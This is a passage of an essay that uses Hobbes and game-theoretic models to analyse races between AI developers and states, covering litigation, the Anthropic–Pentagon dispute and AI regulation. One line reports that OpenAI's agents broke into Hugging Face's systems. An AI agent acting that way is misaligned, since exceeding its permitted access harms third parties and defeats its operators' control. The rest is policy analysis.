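The example takes *p* as given, but B's choice depends on what B expects of A. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, work out where such expectations lead. Their players are the leaders of two countries, who choose between aggression and peace. In AI terms, racing costs a developer *c*, which could include money, danger and a bad conscience. A developer that races alone gains *m*, and one that paces while its rival races loses *d*, which is larger than *m*. A's payoffs are:

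| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0 | −*d* |
| **A races** | *m* − *c* | −*c* |

A developer whose cost is below *m* will race whatever its rival does, and one whose cost is above *d* will always pace. A developer in between wants to do the same as its rival. Each developer knows its own cost but not its rival's, only that costs are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *C*.

Take *m* = 1, *d* = 6 and *C* = 5. Only the 20% of developers with a cost below 1 would race regardless, and all the others would pace if they were sure of their rival. But consider a developer with a cost of 1.5. If it paces, it has a one-in-five chance of losing 6, so it expects to lose 1.2. If it races, it has a four-in-five chance of gaining 1 and pays 1.5 for certain, so it expects to lose only 0.7. It therefore races. In general, developers race if their cost is below

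*m* + (share of rivals expected to race) × (*d* − *m*)

If 20% of developers race, this cutoff is 2. Developers can work that out, so they expect 40% to race, which raises the cutoff to 3. It then rises to 4 and finally to 5, where everybody races. They lose 2.5 on average, but would have lost nothing with joint pacing.

The outcome is much better if some developers would never race. With *C* = 10, those whose costs are above 6, or 40% of the total, pace whatever happens. The cutoff now rises from 1 to 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at

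*mC* / (*C* − (*d* − *m*)) = 2

so 20% of developers race, half of them only out of fear. Making it less harmful to pace alone helps further. If *d* falls from 6 to 3, the cutoff drops to 1.25 and only 12.5% race. For AI this suggests two different kinds of policy. One makes racing costlier for everybody, for instance through liability for accidents. The other protects a developer that has slowed down, perhaps by guaranteeing it access to compute or to a rival's safety-critical discoveries, so that trusting the wrong rival isn't ruinous.

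### Whether talking helps

If most developers would rather pace, they might tell each other so. Baliga and Sjöström show that such talk can work even though a determined racer would say the same thing, since every developer gains if its rival paces.

Before acting, each player says either "Hawk" or "Dove", without penalty or commitment. The very tough players, who have the lowest costs, say Dove and then attack. The peaceable players, who have the highest costs, say Dove sincerely. The fairly tough players in between say Hawk, because doing so lets them predict exactly what will happen next. If both players say Hawk, each knows that the other prefers peace to attacking a peaceful rival, so both are peaceful. If only one says Hawk, both attack. If both say Dove, the peaceable players stay peaceful and risk being attacked by a very tough player.

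Talk helps by removing the fairly tough players from among those who say Dove. Fear would otherwise spread through them from the very tough to the peaceable. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of peace can approach one as *m* approaches zero, even where everyone would attack without talk.

The gain from racing alone, *m*, has to shrink a great deal for this kind of talk to work. With *d* = 6 and *C* = 5, the equations allow peace in half of all meetings when *m* is about 0.14, and in about 93% when *m* is 0.001. They have no solution when *m* is above roughly 0.4, so talk cannot help the developers in the example, whose gain is 1. When the gain is large, too many of the players who say Dove are lying, and a peaceable player cannot safely trust what they say.

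Talk by outsiders can also do harm. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from A's country who wants a conflict and knows how aggressive A really is. A provocative statement from the extremist makes B more likely to attack, and A expects this and attacks too. Even the extremist's silence is bad for peace, because B may conclude that A is too aggressive to need provoking.

### Models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started the formal study of AI races with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team starts with a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance always wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Suppose a team is 0.1 ahead in capability of a rival that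 takes no precautions. It can choose a safety level of just under 0.1 and still win, which leaves about a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could cut the chance to about 20%.

Close races are therefore the dangerous ones. The model's most surprising result is that sufficiently hostile teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that this depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If a small lead helps but doesn't guarantee victory, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. Knowing each other's capabilities does harm mainly when a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only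 moderately hostile, the weaker one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

How risky racing is can change which game the developers are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. One developer's payoffs, at three levels of that risk, are roughly these:

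| Outcome for one developer | 30% risk | 70% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe while the other is safe | 85 | 36 | 6 |
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 48 | 20 | 3 |
| Safe while the other is unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a 30% risk the race is a prisoner's dilemma, at 70% it is an assurance game, and at 95% being safe is better whatever the rival does. The game changes at about 51% and 92%. These figures depend on invented payoffs, so a real company can't use them to decide how much risk is too much. But they show that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree, without noticing, about which game developers are playing.

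The risk in that game falls only on the unsafe developer. Many people fear an AI catastrophe that would hit everyone, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this removes the deterrent. Two states compete to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *S* the share that goes to the loser, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it turns out safe and *D* the damage to each state if it doesn't. Then:

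payoff to the state that deploys first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

payoff to the other state = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so a state considering only whether it is better to be first or second can ignore it, however large it is.

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers the deploying state's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by 10. If *V* is 8, the state that deploys first expects −2 and the other expects −5. Each would rather deploy than let the other do it, even though it expects a loss. The same is true for any *V* between 2 and 12, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region. If the damage rises from 10 to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102. A popular article published by the Lowy Institute, an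 Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region now.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares being first only with being second. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −2. A state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait as well, which makes this an assurance game too. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each side must assume the other will accelerate. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the rivals expect, and the algebra doesn't support it. Tan contrasts this situation with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and can cooperate once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The argument also depends on the damage cancelling out, which happens only if AGI is equally dangerous no matter who deploys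 it or when.

In one variation, Tan drops the assumption that AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, which makes the race worse. A state that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, equal to *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If it puts its own probability at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the value of winning rises by 1 when *D* is 10 and by 10 when *D* is 100. The formula describes the reasoning behind Anthropic's bet, in which fear of AI becomes a reason to build it first.

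In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume a similarly overwhelming prize but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These are the usual reasons for racing, but if they are true, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to attack before it is too late. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's government, which in the United States would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend.

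Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody raced, and that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their argument requires, are 10 each if both states cooperate, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

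A different example in the same paper favors going ahead. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. Holding back would make sense only if the chance of China going ahead were below 10%. The United States would therefore need to be 90% sure that China would hold back too, compared with 11% on the other set of numbers. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and tyranny to the American 10%, and if the total came to more than 20%, holding back would be the better choice. But their case depends heavily on the size of those risks. Their first assumption, that superintelligence is decisive, can also support going ahead, because it makes pacing alone a disaster. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a large loss from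 pacing alone is what makes fear spread.

### Models from 2026

Several models from 2026 specify the conditions for restraint more exactly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad that catastrophe would be, the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the race is.

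The formulas give the following results for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty. The cost is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely.

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If it costs more than 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A large lead can change the game. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 2, which would put evenly matched states in an assurance game. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does. The state that is behind will race, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. It weakens the hope that the leader in AI will slow down first and others will follow. However, their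 model lets each state choose only once, and they acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two firms that can change their speed whenever they like, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of full speed. AI is safe while it stays within the limit that safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

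In the simplest version, the threat is the same at any distance beyond the limit. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing, which means moving along the limit permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. Between these cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, since firms then give up less by staying within the limit.

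In the middle range, firms can hold a slower pace because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race permanently. This is the repeated game of Kavka and Hampton, and it has the same weakness, since it permits war as well as peace. It also shows that self-interested firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a common power.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm's models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators watch their unreleased models.

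Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their compute between customers, safety and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a rule that bound all three and served their joint interest, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

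The racing figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's own contribution is to estimate and explain the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest for the prize, and less to the fact that a company that speeds up bears only a third of the companies' added danger. At a lower starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so it achieves much less than the common rule would. This gives some support to Hobbes, although the rule in the model needs to bind only three companies, much less than he wanted from a sovereign.

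### What would decide which game it is

The models differ less than their titles suggest. Most allow either racing or restraint, depending on a few facts that people can investigate.

The kind of game depends partly on how much a developer would gain by racing while the others paced. For companies the gain has been modest so far, but it would be much larger if being first shut the others out. The size of the gain also affects how seriously to take public support for pacing. Calls for a slower pace from Amodei and other executives are nonbinding messages of the sort Baliga and Sjöström describe, which are informative only if a developer would gain little by racing alone.

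The loss from slowing down when others do not is just as important. Companies usually survive falling behind, but a government that believes superintelligence would be decisive in war will need a great deal of trust before it slows down.

It also matters whether and how soon rivals could see a developer break away. Reliable monitoring of unreleased AI systems would help sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though in a very close and decisive race the same information might encourage corner-cutting.

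The kind of game also depends on how many developers would race whatever the others did. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* mostly sound like moderates, but the political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz suggests that some influential people in the industry want to go fast anyway. If so, the companies are probably in something like an assurance game among players who are unsure of each other's type, a situation in which Chung, Baliga and Sjöström all expect trouble.

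For states, the kind of game depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Two governments that both expected a race to end in catastrophe would be in an assurance game. If only one expected it, that government would be like a moderate facing a dominator, and it would also have reason to race.

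## Companies that live under a government

Game theorists study what developers would do if nobody could make them behave. But AI companies live under governments that can make them do a great deal, so Hobbes's fifth premise, that no common power stands over the parties, seems false for them. How much this matters depends on what governments use that power for.

### Police, property and judges

If armed men from a rival company entered OpenAI's offices, OpenAI would call the police. Hobbes thought that people who could call on the state for protection did not need private armies. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he calls it unlawful for a private man to keep more servants than his estate and lawful business require, because someone the state protects "needeth not the defence of private force".

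Anthropic's long leases show how heavily AI companies rely on property and contract law. They also rely on judges to decide disputes, which Hobbes considers one of the essential powers of a sovereign. Without that power, he writes in chapter 18, everyone keeps "the right of protecting himself by his private strength", which is the condition of war.

xAI tested this power when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out the first version in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

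xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer. In June Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She dismissed the case for good, and Reuters reports that she thought it "futile" to continue.

When Meta hired OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI's head of research compared it to a burglary, but the law treats hiring and burglary very differently. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, explained that xAI, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, had to show that OpenAI actually received and used its secrets. That is hard to prove, so a company whose secrets really were lost might still fail in court. Although xAI had a grievance and a rich, combative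 owner, its only remaining remedy was an appeal.

Musk's suit against Altman failed because he sued too late. A state of nature has no deadlines for suing, because it has no government to set or enforce them.

Governments also punish theft directly, so companies don't have to catch or imprison thieves themselves. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese start-ups.

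### Corporations as subordinate bodies

Hobbes wrote about corporations, and he would probably have found it odd to say that two of them in one country were in a state of nature. In chapter 22 he says that only commonwealths are independent, and that every other organised body is "subordinate to some sovereign power". A chartered company can do only what its charter and the ordinary law allow. If it commits a crime, the sovereign can fine it or dissolve it, and Hobbes calls dissolution capital punishment for a body that exists only on paper. A member who thinks the company has wronged him takes the case to the sovereign's judges, because the company is merely his fellow subject.

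In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, but only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object. One condition was that a safety committee of its parent charity could halt the release of a model. State officials therefore influenced who decides about safety inside OpenAI, although the committee makes the decisions.

Hobbes thought merchants formed corporations to gain a double monopoly, as the only buyers and the only sellers in a trade. In chapter 29 he lists "the great number of corporations", rather than their size, among the diseases of a state, and calls corporations lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man".

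Hobbes treats size as a separate danger. He compares monopolies gathering too much of a country's treasure in one or a few private hands to pleurisy, an inflammation of the chest. He also fears a popular subject who wins over the army, as Julius Caesar did. Frontier AI seems closer to his comparison with pleurisy than to the one with worms, because it has few companies and a great deal of money. A company whose AI could defeat its own country's army would be in Caesar's position, but no company has such a system, and the US government has recently shown that it isn't afraid of an AI company.

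### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The quarrel over those terms went as follows in 2026:

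- **January:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refuses on the 26th.
- **27 February:** Hegseth publicly orders the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **3–6 March:** He makes the formal determination, and the department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
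- **27 August:** Judge Lin, who also heard xAI's case, rules that the government acted illegally.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rules two to one for the department in a parallel case.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear that case.

Most of the dates before August come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes the public order of 27 February in its petition to the court.

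The supply-chain risk label usually applies to foreign adversaries. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on defence work. But a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, reports government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for their other business.

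The two courts considered different statutes and also read the government's motives differently. Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions. This ruling lets the department keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

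Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic. According to Vincent, they argue that the security rationale was a pretext, since the department announced the penalty on social media before beginning any formal process.

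Hobbes says in chapter 28 that losing the sovereign's favour isn't a punishment, because it leaves a man no worse off. By that test, the department could stop buying Claude without punishing Anthropic. But if a government harms someone without first judging that he has broken a law, Hobbes calls that "a hostile act". Keeping other contractors from using Anthropic on defence work looks more like harm of this kind, unless the department was really guarding against sabotage. The courts disagree on roughly that point.

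Hobbes also discusses when a subject may refuse a dangerous or dishonourable task. A man whom the sovereign orders to fight may refuse without injustice if he puts "a sufficient soldier in his place". The department soon had a substitute in OpenAI, but Anthropic hadn't arranged it. Hobbes also allows no refusal that would defeat the purpose of having a government, which includes defence, and Hegseth might have argued that Anthropic's refusal did so.

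Hobbes would have allowed Anthropic to sue. In chapter 21 he says that a subject may take the sovereign to court over a penalty based on an existing law, before judges whom the sovereign appoints. He would have approved less of two courts giving different answers, since he thought that divided powers destroy each other. Still, companies in a state of nature have no power above them, whereas here the government did a good deal of damage to a leading developer in a few weeks, and the developer responded by hiring lawyers.

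The Chinese government has even more power over its companies. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public AI services that can influence opinion, and their output has to reflect "core socialist values". Hobbes gave the sovereign a similar right to have books examined before publication. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later they fined its affiliate Alibaba, which now makes the Qwen models, about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Since the government can restrict which chips a developer buys, it can probably also slow that developer down if it wants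 to.

### What the law leaves to each company

The evidence so far suggests that AI companies are not in a state of nature, but most of it concerns theft, contracts and military supply. Someone could accept all of it and still argue that nobody governs the companies on the most important question, which is how fast to build dangerous systems and with what precautions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hobbes's state of nature as "a state of perfectly private judgment", in which no recognised authority can settle disputes and enforce its decisions. AI developers largely judge their own risks this way. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI chose which work to pause. Another developer that thought the pause too short could say so but had no one to appeal to.

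How good this reply is depends on what the law requires. The most relevant statutes are these.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
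| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

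The EU's law does the most to replace private judgement. The European Commission can decide that a developer has done too little about a risk, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California mostly makes companies follow plans they write themselves. This is better than an unenforced promise, but a company that wants to take more risk can write a weaker plan. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

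The American penalties are also small. Hobbes says in chapter 28 that a penalty smaller than the benefit of the crime is "the price" of the crime, not a punishment. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on short-term compute about every half hour. A developer in a close race could treat a California fine as a minor expense, though it might worry more about the publicity. The European fine could be a real punishment, because it could reach $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

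Congress has gone no further than proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block models without setting binding federal safety standards for developers.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
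- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would directly address the pace of AI development, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, the best models would gain about 21 points in that time, nearly three times the gap between Anthropic and Meta in September. For now, American companies can build as fast as they like, and the June presidential order only asks some of them to submit powerful models for review.

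The reply is therefore mostly right about pace and partly right about safety. Hobbes would have accepted the facts but not the conclusion. He calls the doctrine that each private person is the judge of good and evil actions seditious. But he admits that it is true both in the state of nature and "under civil government in such cases as are not determined by the law", so private judgement alone can't distinguish the two conditions.

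In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that where the sovereign has made no rule, subjects may do as they think best. He calls this "the silence of the law", and his examples include buying, selling and choosing a trade. This is liberty within a state rather than war, because the other laws still apply. OpenAI may train a larger model to get ahead of Anthropic, but Anthropic can rely on the law that forbids OpenAI to burn down its data centre.

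The sovereign can also legislate where the law had been silent. Hobbes mentions that Englishmen could once use force to remove someone who had wrongfully taken their land, until a statute took that liberty away. If a government can allow even private force and later forbid it, a right to train models without a licence hardly shows that there is no government.

This answer works for the companies' relations with each other, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Most of the liberties on Hobbes's list mainly affect the people who use them, whereas a developer that accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe accepts it for the public too. General law offers some protection, since people can sue over harm that AI products cause, as the parents of a California teenager did in August 2025 when they sued OpenAI over his suicide. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after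 a disaster that left no survivors. The householder who locks his chests at least knows that the law forbids burglary, while in most places the public has no similar assurance against a careless developer.

Even so, war for Hobbes requires a known will to fight, so carelessness doesn't count as war. He would more likely have blamed the government. He held that a sovereign's duty is the safety of the people, and that any grant of liberty that leaves the sovereign unable to protect them is void. By his standards, a government that believed the warnings from inside the companies and still made no rule would be failing in that duty. Americans who want slower AI need Congress to pass a statute, which is much easier, at least on paper, than creating a sovereign, as people without one must do.

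### Paying for the rules and living under several of them

It may be harder in practice partly because the companies help to write the rules. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz announced as its first target Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed a stricter California bill that would have required safety testing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

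Hobbes accepted lobbying. He thought that a man whose private interest is before an assembly may make as many friends there as he can. Even if the man were to "hire such friends with money", Hobbes wouldn't consider it unjust unless a law forbade it. Lobbying is decent evidence that a common power exists, because companies wouldn't spend $100 million to influence rules they could ignore.

The problem is deeper if the government gives way out of fear. In chapter 28 Hobbes says that benefits a sovereign grants a subject out of fear of his power are really "sacrifices", and that they encourage him to extort more. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the US government hasn't reached this point, since it was willing to cut off one of its best suppliers. But when the appeals court refused to suspend the ban in April, it referred to the department's need for "vital AI technology during an active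 military conflict", MeriTalk reports. If only one company could supply that technology, the government might find it much harder to refuse that company.

The companies also answer to several governments that disagree about how to regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a developer in San Francisco must publish safety plans under state law while the federal government tries to remove such requirements. The EU's rules bind American companies that offer their models there, but a company can avoid the rules by keeping its models out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

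A company that leaves one market is still subject to its home government. The bigger gap in enforcement is between companies under different governments. The police could arrest Linwei Ding because he lived in California. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, no court could easily compel them to answer. Anthropic published its evidence and argued that the episode strengthened the case for export controls, which made the dispute partly a matter for governments.

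## Why Hobbes thought anarchy among states more bearable, and whether AI changes that

Governments have no judge above them to settle such disputes. Hobbes thought they suffered much less from this than ungoverned people do.

### The posture of gladiators

In chapter 13, Hobbes writes that kings are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns and garrisons on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He calls this a posture of war, but says that kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so it does not bring the misery that individuals suffer when nobody governs them.

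Hobbes thought anarchy among states more bearable because their readiness for war protects their subjects' work. Someone alone in the state of nature can't plough a field and guard it at the same time, but a king can post soldiers on the frontier and leave everyone else free to work. States can therefore be at war in Hobbes's sense for generations while their people farm, build and trade.

States can have all the dangerous liberty of ungoverned people and still be much better off. Hobbes describes that liberty in Chapter 30, where he says that "the law of nations and the law of nature is the same thing". A sovereign has the same right to protect his people as anyone has to protect their own body, and he answers to no court except his conscience. This passage is about what states may do to each other, while the gladiators passage is about how much their subjects suffer.

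Under the law of nature, states should also seek peace, keep their agreements, protect envoys and accept arbitration. Hedley Bull (1981) says in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* that these precepts contain most of the basic rules by which states have coexisted since Hobbes's time. But he adds that states have to follow them only when it is safe, and that it often isn't.

### Why Hobbes did not ask for a world sovereign

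Hobbes never says that sovereigns should set up a sovereign over themselves, though this might seem to follow if they have the same rights as ungoverned people. Bull thinks the idea of a covenant among sovereigns didn't occur to him. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, finds it implausible that Hobbes couldn't imagine a world state, because any educated European of the time knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed to rule the world. Grewal is probably right, so Hobbes's silence needs explaining.

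The remark about industry is the only explanation in *Leviathan*, but Grewal finds more material in *De Cive*, Hobbes's earlier book on politics. There Hobbes says that a state's defence requires intelligence about its neighbours first, and forts, arms and money second. A state can watch its neighbours and wait behind its walls, so it has less need than a lone individual to strike first. Hobbes also says that "military activity is like gambling", because most people who try to get rich by it end up poorer.

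Later readers added reasons that Hobbes didn't give. Bull takes one from Spinoza, who observed that people sleep, fall ill and grow old, while a state can defend itself without depending on any one person. Another comes from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. A single blow can kill a person, but war is a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and even defeat may be "a passing evil that can be remedied". Bull adds that states are unequally vulnerable, since great powers have less to fear than small ones and islands have often had less to fear than their neighbours on land.

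States can also provide for themselves. A country of millions can grow food, train doctors and settle disputes without help from a world government, whereas an individual can do little of this alone. Bull also points out that people form states partly to resist outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders.

These reasons show only that anarchy among states is bearable. Bull illustrates the trade-off between order at home and security from other states by imagining that all states agreed to disarm completely. They would still want police to keep order, and each state's police would then worry its neighbours. Few people would give up their police to end that worry.

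### Whether "Hobbesian" realism misreads Hobbes

Realists in international relations hold that states without a common power must compete for strength to survive. Many of them treat Hobbes as a founder of their school. Grewal quotes the Hobbes scholar Noel Malcolm, who thinks their version of him is an ideal type at best and "at worst" a caricature. Monthathip, in *International anarchy?*, objects that they impose modern concepts on him. According to The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said*, Hobbes never meant his comparison of individuals and states to be a strict parallel, because the threat to people's existence drops once they have a state. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* argues that even his account of anarchy among individuals leaves room for cooperation.

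Realists often quote a lawyer in a late dialogue by Hobbes, who says that nations can't expect lasting peace because no common power can punish them. Grewal replies that Hobbes disdained lawyers, wrote the dialogue partly to undermine the lawyer's views, and never published it.

Grewal himself thinks Hobbes expected properly governed states to live in peace with each other, because such states would be secure enough not to fear one another and would not want wars of glory. Good government at home would therefore bring peace abroad. The reading is attractive, but Grewal admits that it is speculative, and it fits awkwardly with Hobbes's claim that sovereigns are in a posture of war "in all times".

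The critics are right that Hobbes thought anarchy among states more bearable than anarchy among individuals, and the realists are right that he didn't call it peace. This matters for the common argument that the United States and China must race to develop AI to survive because they have no government above them. Hobbes accepted that states have no common government, but he would have asked why these two could no longer protect their subjects.

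### When an enemy can destroy a state in an afternoon

Nuclear weapons gave later writers an answer. *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) calls it the Nuclear World Government Argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People need a sovereign because anyone can kill anyone else and nobody can make themselves safe alone.
2. States used to manage without one because no enemy could destroy a state at a stroke, and each could protect its own people.
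3. A nuclear-armed enemy can now destroy a state's cities in an afternoon without first defeating its army, and no defence can reliably stop it.
4. States therefore need a sovereign for the same reason that people do.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that the spread of nuclear weapons also made states more equal, and so more like the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Grewal notes that Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, came to support a world state because of the danger of nuclear war.

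Bull had doubts about the argument. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so states are still unequally vulnerable. More importantly, the nuclear danger seemed to have made anarchy safer. Fear of death kept the nuclear powers armed and facing each other without fighting, in what Hobbes called the "posture of gladiators", and many people saw this as a new guarantee of peace.

This reply depends on a difference between people and states. In Hobbes's state of nature, killing someone in their sleep ends the threat from them, so striking first makes sense. But a state with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after its cities are destroyed. Two such states are as vulnerable to each other as Hobbes's individuals, but neither gains anything by striking first.

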